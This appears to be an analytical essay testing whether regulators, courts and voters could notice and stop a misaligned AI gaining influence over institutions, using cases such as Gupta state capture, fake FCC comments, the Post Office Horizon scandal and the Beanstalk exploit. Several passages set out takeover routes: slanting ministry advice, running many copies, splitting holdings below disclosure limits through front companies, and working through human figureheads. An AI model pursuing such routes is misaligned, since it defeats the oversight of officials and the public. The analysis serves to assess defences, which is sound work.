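The brothers Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta captured parts of the South African state without a secret police of their own. They ran a family business and were friends of Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018. A judicial commission under Raymond Zondo later investigated what South Africans call state capture, in which a private group takes control of several organs of a state at once. According to *Part VI, Vol. 3* of the Zondo Commission's final report, the Guptas targeted government departments and state-owned companies from at least 2011.

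The Guptas' first, crude method was to work with officials to invent public projects and then take the money. In October 2011, for example, the agriculture department of the Free State province gave a contract to a company called Nulane without competitive bidding. The commission concluded that the contract seemed designed mainly to move public funds to the Guptas. They also took kickbacks from foreign companies that won contracts with Transnet, the state rail and ports company. At first the kickbacks went straight to Gupta companies in the United Arab Emirates. Later they passed through chains of front companies. The last local laundering network that the commission traced operated until July 2017.

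The purchase of the Optimum coal mine exposed much of this. The buyer was a company owned partly by the Guptas and partly by the president's son, and the commission found that nearly all the money came from crime. The Public Protector, an independent official who investigates government misconduct, centred her October 2016 report on the purchase. By then Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, had said publicly that the Guptas offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand, and that he refused. In 2017 journalists published a large collection of leaked emails from Gupta companies. Zuma resigned in February 2018, and the brothers left the country that year.

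The scheme ran for about five years before the Public Protector's report and for more than a year after it. Overlapping checks eventually exposed it, with an official, a watchdog and the press each supplying part of the evidence, but they did not stop it from consuming a great deal of public money. Daily Maverick (2025) put the spending tainted by state capture at R57 billion, of which the Guptas received R15 billion.

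The government has slowly recovered more of this money than one might expect. It had recovered R2.9 billion by October 2022 and nearly R11 billion by 2025, according to *Significant progress made in implementing State Capture Commission recommendations* from SAnews, the government news agency. By November 2026 the total was R17.2 billion, according to the agency's *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture* (2026). That is about 30% of the tainted spending. Six court cases had ended, all with convictions, and another 15 were in progress. A court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite the brothers in April 2023, and Business Report (2026) described them as still wanted.

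Repairing the institutions has been harder than recovering the money. The government counts 34 of its 60 promised actions as complete or substantially complete, but Zondo publicly disputes that his recommendations are being carried out (Mafisa, 2026, *'It is disappointing': Zondo says state capture commission recommendations remain unimplemented*). The independent agency he wanted to fight corruption in public purchasing still did not exist four years after his report (Grange, 2026, *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*). The Constitutional Court has since struck down the 2024 law on public purchasing because of how the government's majority passed it, and the ruling set back four of the reforms.

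Similarly, in Peru, Fujimori's successor, Alejandro Toledo, said in 2004 that he had been unable to remove corrupt judges because the law protected the independence of the courts. People repairing a captured institution have to respect legal limits that a captor can ignore when taking it over.

### Easy to start, hard to keep secret

Both schemes were easy to start because the people behind them had a president's backing. Montesinos controlled President Fujimori's intelligence service in Peru, and the Guptas were friends of President Zuma in South Africa. An outside AI would have to build such a connection from nothing. An AI that already advised a president would be better placed, though it would still have no authority to dismiss a finance minister or reassign a judge.

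Both schemes ended once documents reached someone the captor did not control. The captor had to pay the bribes every month, and each new recipient could also keep copies of the documents. Capture by advice would be cheaper and could last longer, since nobody would have a guilty secret to sell, but it would give the AI less control. Montesinos could threaten a congressman with a tape, whereas an official who loses faith in an AI adviser can stop using it, unless the office can no longer manage without one.

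The two cases also suggest that exposure works best when it identifies particular people. Voters could recognise Montesinos on the screen, and prosecutors could charge him. If an investigation found that an AI had slanted thousands of reports, officials could switch it off, but they would still have to work out which decisions to reopen. That could take many years, as South Africa has spent eight years on contracts even though they left a trail of payments.

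### Do floods of false comments change decisions?

Many American regulators must publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before adopting it. Moss and Carpenter count this procedure among the defences against capture because it lets people outside the industry object. But anyone with suitable software can submit comments that appear to come from such people.

The largest known case of fake public comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign whose contractors produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, mostly by attaching real people's names to messages they had never approved.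 On the other side, a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, because the chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules in 2015 and had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived. Genuine comments seem to have had as little effect. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments that were not copies of a form letter and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. The fake comments may still have helped the commission by making it easier to dismiss public opinion as unreliable.

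Those comments needed only simple templates, and their repeated wording helped investigators find them. AI can word each comment differently, which removes that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received. People he tested could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

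In June 2025 the board of the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted seven to five to reject rules meant to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that many had come through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help run campaigns, and that a few people told agency staff they had not sent the messages in their names. The vote was close enough that the comments could have changed the result, but gas companies and other opponents were also lobbying the board, and nobody has shown which of these changed a member's mind.

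This is weak evidence that mass comments can capture a regulator. They may matter most when a board is undecided and treats the number of messages as a measure of public feeling. Agencies could reduce that risk by checking identities or by giving weight to arguments instead of the number of comments. But giving weight to arguments brings back the problem of information, because an AI can also write a long, expert and misleading comment that a small staff would need weeks to check.

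### Are corporations already powerful non-human agents?

A corporation has no body, but it can outlive its founders and pursue profit at other people's expense. A large one can do things that no individual could, yet corporations have not taken over the world. Katja Grace, whose case against AI catastrophe stresses the power that comes from society, uses corporations to test the argument that powerful agents with the wrong goals must lead to disaster. She suggests that the argument, if sound, should apply to them too.

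The law has power over companies. It can fine a company, open its records, break it up or dissolve it, and send its directors to prison. After state capture in South Africa, for example, the software company SAP and the consultancy McKinsey both agreed in 2024 to pay large sums to settle American investigations into bribery connected with South African state-owned companies. Each had far more expertise than most of the officials it dealt with, but neither could avoid investigation.

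But every important decision in a corporation passes through employees who have consciences, careers and families, and some of them talk to prosecutors or refuse to take part. Executives who would pollute a river for profit still need clean air themselves. Corporations also make decisions slowly, through meetings, and cannot copy their best lawyers. These limits come from a corporation's human members, and they would weaken or disappear in a company run by AI. The analogy therefore supports the sceptics most strongly while humans still do much of a company's work.

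The law is also only a partial check. The industries Stigler described obeyed the law while helping to write it. SAP and McKinsey settled years after the contracts in question, long after the money had moved. The analogy may better support the view that law keeps powerful organisations tolerable with help from competitors, employees and the press. An AI acting through companies would face the same law but perhaps less of that help.

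Lobbying by corporations that make AI differs from capture by the AI itself. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. If a regulator gave way to such a campaign against the public interest, this would be regulatory capture of the kind Stigler described, but it would not show whether any AI system wanted power. The people behind the campaign would be known, and voters could punish the politicians who took the money.

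Corporate lobbying could also help a misaligned AI gain influence. Companies that defeat a requirement for outside testing may remove the check that would have revealed a misaligned system, even if they sincerely believe their systems are safe. A company's lobbyists may also use its own AI to draft their arguments, which would let a misaligned system influence regulators through respectable people. To tell whether the company or its AI had shaped the arguments, investigators would have to compare what the company asked the AI to write with what the AI produced.

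## Are regulators and courts slow but sure?

The sceptics expect regulators and courts to be slow but to act in the end. An investigation into what an AI had written for a company's lobbyists, for example, could take years. They claim that a response will come, and that it will come while people can still undo the harm. Resisting capture requires both. The response lag, which is the time between the start of a harmful course of action and an effective institutional response, has ranged from a few months to more than twenty years even where nobody had captured the regulator or the court, and a captured regulator might never respond.

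### Twenty years of Google's search contracts

Google paid browser companies, phone makers and phone networks to make its search engine the default, which few people change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google's exclusive deals covered roughly half of all American searches and by 2021 cost the company $26.3 billion a year. The brief is one side's account, but it draws heavily on the trial judge's findings. Much of this timeline comes from the brief and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

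| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Google starts paying Apple to be the only default search engine in the Safari browser |
| 2012–13 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates Google and decides not to sue over search |
| October 2020 | The Justice Department and 11 states sue; 38 more states and territories follow within about two months |
| September–November 2023 | Trial |
| August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising |
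| September 2025 | Mehta decides on remedies |
| December 2025 | Mehta enters the final judgment |
| January–February 2026 | Google appeals, and so do the government and the states, which want stronger remedies |
| October 2026 | The government files its final brief, with no date yet set for the appeal hearing |

The government sued Google about fifteen years after the company's first exclusive deal with Apple, and the final judgment came about five years later. Google's share of American searches grew from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020.

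Officials could have acted much earlier. FTC lawyers advised the commissioners to sue over Google's exclusive deals with mobile companies. According to EPIC (2021), a privacy group, the commissioners declined because they considered mobile search only a small part of the market, which soon stopped being true. Google's defence, *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, quotes FTC staff who doubted that default status on browsers made the deals exclusive. So the case for acting looked weakest at the time when officials could have acted most easily. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: people can easily change a new technology before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, changing it has become expensive.

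### What the remedy changed

Mehta banned the exclusive deals. Google can still pay to be the default search engine, but its partners must be free to change the default every year. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index and certain data about how people use its search engine. For five years, it must supply them with search results and text advertisements. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries. The limit then falls, to give competitors a reason to build their own search engines.

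Removing only the exclusive clauses would have left Google with the data and income it had gained from them. According to the Justice Department's brief, Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a small rival founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60% of queries with its own technology but closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not get good distribution. A ruling in 2025 could help future rivals, but it came too late for Neeva.

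Mehta refused two stronger measures. He would not make Google sell its Chrome browser, because he found the causal link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance too weak. He also refused to ban payments for default status. He accepted that a ban could encourage competition, and that without one Google's partners would have an incentive to stay with Google because it could pay more. But he thought the risk that a ban might harm those partners was reason enough not to impose one, although he could not predict the harm with any certainty. The government argues on appeal that he should have put restoring competition first.

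An AI that many organisations relied on could benefit from the same caution. Suppose a court found that a supplier's system had been slanting one ministry's decisions. The court might still hesitate to order the system switched off if hospitals and tax offices also used it.

Google has accepted some of the changes while it appeals. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reported that the company did not try to postpone the one-year limit on certain contracts, but did ask to delay sharing its data because it could not recover its trade secrets if it later won. Mehta turned down the request in May 2026 because the data-sharing was "still months away", MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported. Both sides have since asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC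 Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The case may have restrained Google even before it produced a remedy. Interviewed in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls the remedies cowardly but credits years of litigation with keeping Google from disruptive takeovers. His claim is hard to check because nobody can count the takeovers Google would otherwise have attempted. In the same interview, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University blames the judges less than the enforcers, who had not assembled the engineers to rebut Google's claim that separating its systems would be almost impossible. A court that had to remove an AI from a government department would face a similar problem if the supplier employed most of the people who understood the system.

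The Google case supports the first part of the sceptics' claim but only partly supports the second. Regulators and courts acted against one of the richest companies in the world and ended its exclusive deals, but they have not yet undone the effects of those deals. Google also had a known address and obeyed the court's orders, unlike a misaligned AI working through front companies.

### The Post Office and its computer

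In the Google case, a court was trying to correct harm a company had done. In Britain's Post Office scandal, the courts did much of the harm themselves by relying on a faulty computer system.

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches, usually as small independent businesses. From 1999 the Post Office gave them an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Software errors could make it look as though money was missing. In 2015, for example, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The screen froze, the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that had never existed.

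The Post Office made subpostmasters pay for such shortfalls. Many used their savings or borrowed from relatives. Others faced charges of theft, fraud or false accounting, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases. It could prosecute without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

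A change in the law made these convictions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing this rule. It thought that the rule was impractical for increasingly complex systems and that most computer errors were easy to detect. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

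This might have been reasonable if defendants could have looked for such evidence, but the records that would have shown a fault belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. As a result, a subpostmaster who said the figures were wrong usually could not explain why.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge found that Horizon had been working properly and that the money was really missing. He had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

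### Nineteen years from complaint to judgment

The subpostmasters noticed something wrong and reported it, often repeatedly, as sceptics hope witnesses will. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, began complaining about Horizon in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. But many callers remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Reports from hundreds of independent witnesses are powerful evidence if somebody compares them, but each subpostmaster's report looked like an excuse when taken alone.

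*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and Bates helped form a campaign group the same year. In July 2013, investigators from the accounting firm Second Sight reported that Horizon had contained faults. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that one of its expert witnesses, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The convicted subpostmasters did not learn of the warning until 2020.

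A civil case by 555 subpostmasters, funded by outside investors, finally succeeded. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts from elsewhere. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. But the other people who had been convicted still had to appeal individually, and many had lost all trust in the courts. Fewer than 100 people had cleared their names by January 2024, when a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry. In May, 24 years after Bates first complained, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining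 convictions at once. Some of the people it cleared had already died.

Campaigners, journalists, a determined judge, a television company and Parliament together got the error corrected. Government compensation has also repaired part of the financial damage. But the courts, working case by case, upheld the error for years, and Parliament had to pass an unusual act to override their verdicts.

### A machine's word against a person's

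People at the Post Office defended Horizon, though it had no aims and nobody had designed it to deceive. Williams concluded that some of them knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors. Officials who bought a faulty AI could defend it in the same way, even if it never tried to persuade them.

An AI might also be harder to challenge than Horizon, which produced figures but could not explain them to a judge. An AI system could give a fluent reason for every decision it had influenced, and write a different one for each complaint. The subpostmasters eventually won partly because Horizon's errors left technical traces that independent experts could find, whereas slanted advice may contain no single identifiable error.

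In one respect, an AI is easier to test than a human witness. An expert can give the same version of the system the old file again, change one detail such as the applicant's name, and see whether its advice changes. A court could repeat this test hundreds of times. But the supplier would have to keep that version and the records, and somebody outside the company would need the right to examine them.

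If courts presume that an AI system was working properly, each person it has harmed must prove otherwise, often with evidence that only the supplier has. Requiring the side that relies on the system to show that it was reliable would give the supplier a reason to keep good records. But it would also make some honest prosecutions slower and more expensive, which is why Parliament dropped the old rule. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption about computers.

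### Two AI services that went offline quickly

Some regulators have moved much faster once they decided to act. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. There had also been a data breach ten days earlier. The authority's president used an urgent procedure to act before the full board met. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

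OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about two days. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data for training. The rest of the case moved at the usual speed. The authority did not fine OpenAI the €15 million until December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

Switching off the official service did not stop everyone from using it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the shutdown and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

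The American government acted even more abruptly on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order reached the company at 5:21pm Washington time. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced the same day that it would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that a US official confirmed the order.

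The government used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. It imposed them through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of these controls to AI models unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

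Both governments could move quickly because a single known company ran the service on computers it controlled, and that company had too much to lose by disobeying. Officials also had legal powers to act before arguing their case, without having to prove that anyone had been harmed, work out who had relied on the AI, or reopen past decisions. Mehta had to do much more, since he was redesigning a market whose participants had adapted to Google over two decades.

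Acting first also makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a minor problem. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe AI through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". A captured government could also use such a power against a rival AI that was exposing the captor.

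These orders are good evidence that governments can switch off a commercial AI service. They are weaker evidence that governments could stop an AI that was trying to capture an institution. Somebody would first have to suspect the AI, and slanted advice might not raise suspicion. If copies were running on rented servers under several companies' names, officials would need to find them all. Even after a shutdown, the decisions the AI had already influenced would stand until somebody reviewed them.

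### How often do countries turn back?

Courts and regulators may be unable to act if the AI already controls the government. Political scientists have studied a human version of this problem, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, press and elections that could remove them.

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell, Hellmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined how well democracies avoid sliding towards autocracy and how well they survive a slide once it begins. It counted a slide when a country's score fell by at least 0.1 over a continuous period of decline, on an index from 0 to 1 that measures how free and fair elections are and the freedoms they depend on. Since 1900, most democracies had been good at avoiding slides, but only about one in five survived as democracies once a slide began. Of the 59 slides since 1993, 36 had ended in the breakdown of democracy. Democracies whose courts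 could constrain the government were more likely to survive.

*When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful figure. It counts 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a period of democratic decline led within a few years to a period of recovery. About 52% of all declines became U-turns, and the share was 73% over the last thirty years. In 90% of U-turns, the country returned to at least its earlier level of democracy.

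These findings are compatible because the two studies count different things. If a country's democracy collapses and returns four years later, Boese and colleagues count it as a failure, while Nord and colleagues count it as a success. Nord and colleagues also include countries that were already autocracies and became harsher before loosening again.

These recoveries may not last, however. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found that about nine in ten apparent recoveries since the mid-1990s gave way to renewed decline within five years. After a leader leaves office, judges loyal to that leader, weakened watchdogs and a habit of breaking rules may remain. Peru and South Africa had similar trouble repairing their institutions.

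Elected leaders are an imperfect guide to what an AI could do. A president who wants to dismantle democracy starts with the power to appoint judges and command the police, which an AI lacks. But voters know who the president is and can elect somebody else. They cannot vote out an AI adviser, and a new government might keep using it because government staff already depend on it. Leaders also grow old and quarrel with their allies. AI systems do not age, but suppliers replace them far more often than countries hold elections, and a new model may not share the old one's aims. A routine upgrade could therefore remove a misaligned adviser even if nobody had noticed the misalignment.

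The research also relies on visible signs of decline, such as a government closing newspapers or banning opposition parties. If an AI captured ministries by advising them, the country's score might not change.

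## Would the build-up of influence take long enough to be noticed?

Slow courts and regulators would matter less if the AI also gained influence slowly. Sceptics expect that it would, because influence over institutions depends on trust, office and wealth, which people take time to grant. A ministry may review its software suppliers only when their contracts expire. About a third of the United States Senate comes up for election every two years, so even an AI that controlled the winner of every contested seat would need two elections to gain a majority. Trust can take as long to gain as office. The attackers who put a backdoor in the xz compression software first spent about two years contributing useful work to it.

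Large holdings also attract attention. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a company listed in the United States normally has to disclose the stake publicly. If a little-known firm suddenly won half of a government's contracts, rivals and journalists would ask who owned it. On this view, an AI could gain only a little influence before somebody looked into it.

### Does planning far ahead help?

In a 2022 essay, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave another reason to doubt that an AI could outmanoeuvre everyone else. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but they think greater intelligence helps less as plans grow longer. They also think a takeover would need plans lasting years, such as founding companies to raise money and winning political campaigns in several countries. They compare this to weather forecasting, where large computer models beat simple rules for the next few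 days but do only about as well further ahead, because the weather is so unpredictable.

Barak and Edelman see a similar pattern in test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, future mayors about 0.6, and future doctors higher than either. If long-range decisions rewarded mental ability most, one would expect the executives and mayors to have outscored the doctors. Barak and Edelman add that an AI with long-term plans would compete against people who also had AI for shorter tasks, such as writing software and finding security flaws. A company with a human chief executive and AI engineers might do as well as one run entirely by AI.

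Several readers argued in the comments that the Swedish scores are poor evidence about a mind far outside the human range, because they compare humans with other humans. They also argued that companies choose leaders for charisma and connections, which would lower leaders' average score even if intelligence helped at every level. One reader objected that wealth and technology have grown steadily for a long time, so a planner can rely on some trends far into the future. Barak answered that a simple forecast would capture those trends nearly as well. He also expected people to keep an AI out of power unless it was far better than human leaders. The reader replied that the AI could work through a human figurehead and that many people would volunteer.

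The argument works better against an elaborate plot than against an AI that gains influence by being useful. An AI can become more useful to a ministry one task at a time, accepting whatever access officials offer, without having to predict who will win the next election. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, but the experiments with debaters and canvassers are evidence against this. Their point about people with AI tools is stronger, since those tools could help an auditor notice the build-up of influence and respond sooner.

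### Many copies and small holdings

The main reply to the sceptics is that software can build trust slowly in many places at once. Winning the trust of one software project might still take an AI two years, but a thousand copies, each working on a different project, would win the trust of a thousand projects in the same two years.

Small holdings could also escape the rules for large ones. Ten front companies with 4% each would together own 40% of a business, yet each would stay below the 5% limit. American law counts investors who act together as one holder, but a regulator has to find out that they are acting together. Copies of one AI might leave less evidence of this than human plotters do when they agree on a plan, because the copies might need to agree on very little.

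Using the holdings can expose them, though. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes a cryptocurrency trader, known as Humpy, who spread votes in one project over several addresses. The researchers linked the addresses by checking which ones had voted against ending a scheme that was making Humpy money. An AI's front companies would run the same risk, because capture requires them to push decisions repeatedly in the same direction. But cryptocurrency projects publish every vote automatically, so the pattern would be harder to find in a ministry, which does not publish all the advice that shaped its decisions.

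### How far could influence grow before a response?

A simple model shows how fast a response needs to be. Suppose an AI's influence doubles every *d* months and the response lag is *L* months. Before the response, its influence grows by a factor of:

2^(*L*/*d*)

| Response lag | Growth if influence doubles yearly | If it doubles every six months | If it doubles quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
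| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 60 months | 32 times | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |

The growth in influence during the lag depends only on the ratio of the lag, *L*, to the doubling time, *d*, so halving the lag helps exactly as much as making each doubling take twice as long. If influence doubles every three months, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth from 256 times to 16. The cases against Google and over the Post Office's computer system took far longer than 24 months.

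Some businesses have grown almost this fast. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold, doubling every six to eight months. Revenue differs from influence over institutions, and this growth was public. But the customers all made their decisions to buy at human speed, and total revenue still grew quickly because so many were deciding at the same time.

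Growth like this has to flatten. A company with $1 billion in revenue that grew tenfold every year would take in $100 trillion after five years, which is close to the output of the whole world economy. Influence over one institution has an even clearer ceiling, because nobody can steer more than all of its decisions. A common way to include the ceiling is the logistic formula, in which *s* is the share of decisions the AI steers at the start and *t* is the number of months since then:

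share after *t* months = *s* × 2^(*t*/*d*) / (1 − *s* + *s* × 2^(*t*/*d*))

If the AI starts with 1% of a ministry's decisions, after 24 months it steers about 4% with yearly doubling and 72% with quarterly doubling. The ceiling keeps the share from going above 100%, but it does not slow growth much until the AI already steers a large share of the decisions. Growth might flatten earlier because the AI probably wins over the most easily influenced officials first, competitors want the same customers, and more people have a chance to notice a large influence than a small one.

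The value of *d* depends mostly on the slowest step that the AI cannot avoid. Suppose each doubling takes one week of the AI's own work and eleven weeks of waiting while officials hold meetings, check references and sign contracts. An AI that worked ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 weeks to only 11.1. This supports the sceptics wherever people have to approve each step.

However, the waiting time varies a great deal. Winning an election takes years and a public contract may take months, but an official can start relying on a new tool within weeks, and software can buy shares in less than a second. An AI that only gave advice could therefore spread much faster than one that sought formal power, and its influence would not appear in election results or share registers.

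### Seen, understood, acted on

A slow build-up of influence protects an institution only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts. Human leaders have taken control of institutions legally and in public. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. They adopted a new constitution within about a year, then lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. Critics warned at the time that this would weaken the courts. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change in November 2012, but many of the judges never returned to their old posts. The European Parliament did not begin the EU's formal procedure against Hungary until 2018.

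Hungary was typical. Most of the democratic declines since 1993 that Boese and colleagues counted were just as public and still ended in breakdown.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay compared misaligned AI to climate change, which scientists have measured for decades while governments have responded slowly. The reader expected companies to train away each visible failure without finding its cause. Someone replied that pollution mostly harms people other than the polluter, whereas a misaligned AI is more like a dishonest employee, who harms the company itself and so gives it a reason to act. That may be true of an AI that steals from its owner. But if an AI slants the advice it gives a ministry, most of the harm falls on the public, and the officials who use the AI may be satisfied with it.

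Even experts who are looking for a change can find it hard to understand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

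Outsiders could check even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

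These figures measure what models can do, so they do not give a value for *d*, but they matter more for the response. If progress has doubled in speed, a regulator's two-year study of an AI system will span what used to be four years of progress, and its findings may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

### Twenty-eight hours at Beanstalk

The theft from Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, shows how quickly somebody can take over an institution when no step requires a human. Beanstalk issued a coin meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited certain tokens received votes on how to run the project, and its software carried out any proposal that passed.

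An ordinary Beanstalk proposal could take effect only after voting closed, but an emergency procedure let one take effect at once if it had at least two-thirds of the votes and had been public for at least 24 hours. On 16 April 2022 someone submitted two proposals. According to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, one would transfer the project's funds to the attacker and the other would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Other accounts say the theft itself was disguised as the donation. *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022) gives a timeline in which the malicious proposal was public for nearly 28 hours.

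The attacker had almost no votes during that time, and got them with a flash loan. This is a loan that needs no security because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the software cancels everything, including the loan. The attacker then did four things in a single transaction:

1. Borrowed more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency.
2. Exchanged it for tokens that carried votes and deposited them, which gave the attacker about 80% of the votes, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).
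3. Used the emergency procedure to carry out the proposal and take the project's funds.
4. Exchanged the tokens back, repaid the loan and kept the rest.

The transaction took less than 13 seconds. News reports often put the loss at $182 million, but that includes Beanstalk's own coins, which the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, later destroyed. Their *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft of other assets at about $77 million.

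Beanstalk did have a waiting period, but it applied to the proposal and not to the votes. Anyone who checked the attacker's holdings during those 28 hours would have seen little to worry about. As gmhacker.eth explains, the ordinary procedure was safe from this attack because it counted votes only after voting closed, and the attacker would have had to repay the loan before then.

People also missed chances to stop it. Members of the project had warned about this kind of attack months earlier, but the founders dismissed their concerns. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reported that the developers saw the proposal and found it strange, but did not understand what it would do. They shut down the voting system after the theft and later gave its powers to a group whose members had to approve changes jointly.

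The Beanstalk theft lasted seconds, so it is only loosely comparable to capture, which has to last. Most institutions also rely on people to carry out their decisions, which Beanstalk did not. If a stranger gained 80% of the votes on a town council for 13 seconds and approved a payment, the treasurer would still have to make it and could refuse.

### Delay as a defence

Waiting periods have worked in some other cryptocurrency projects. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) covers 28 attacks and incidents at projects that let token holders vote. One target was Indexed Finance, which still held some funds although most people had lost interest in it. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying its tokens and then proposed to take control of the funds. One of the founders urged members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it.

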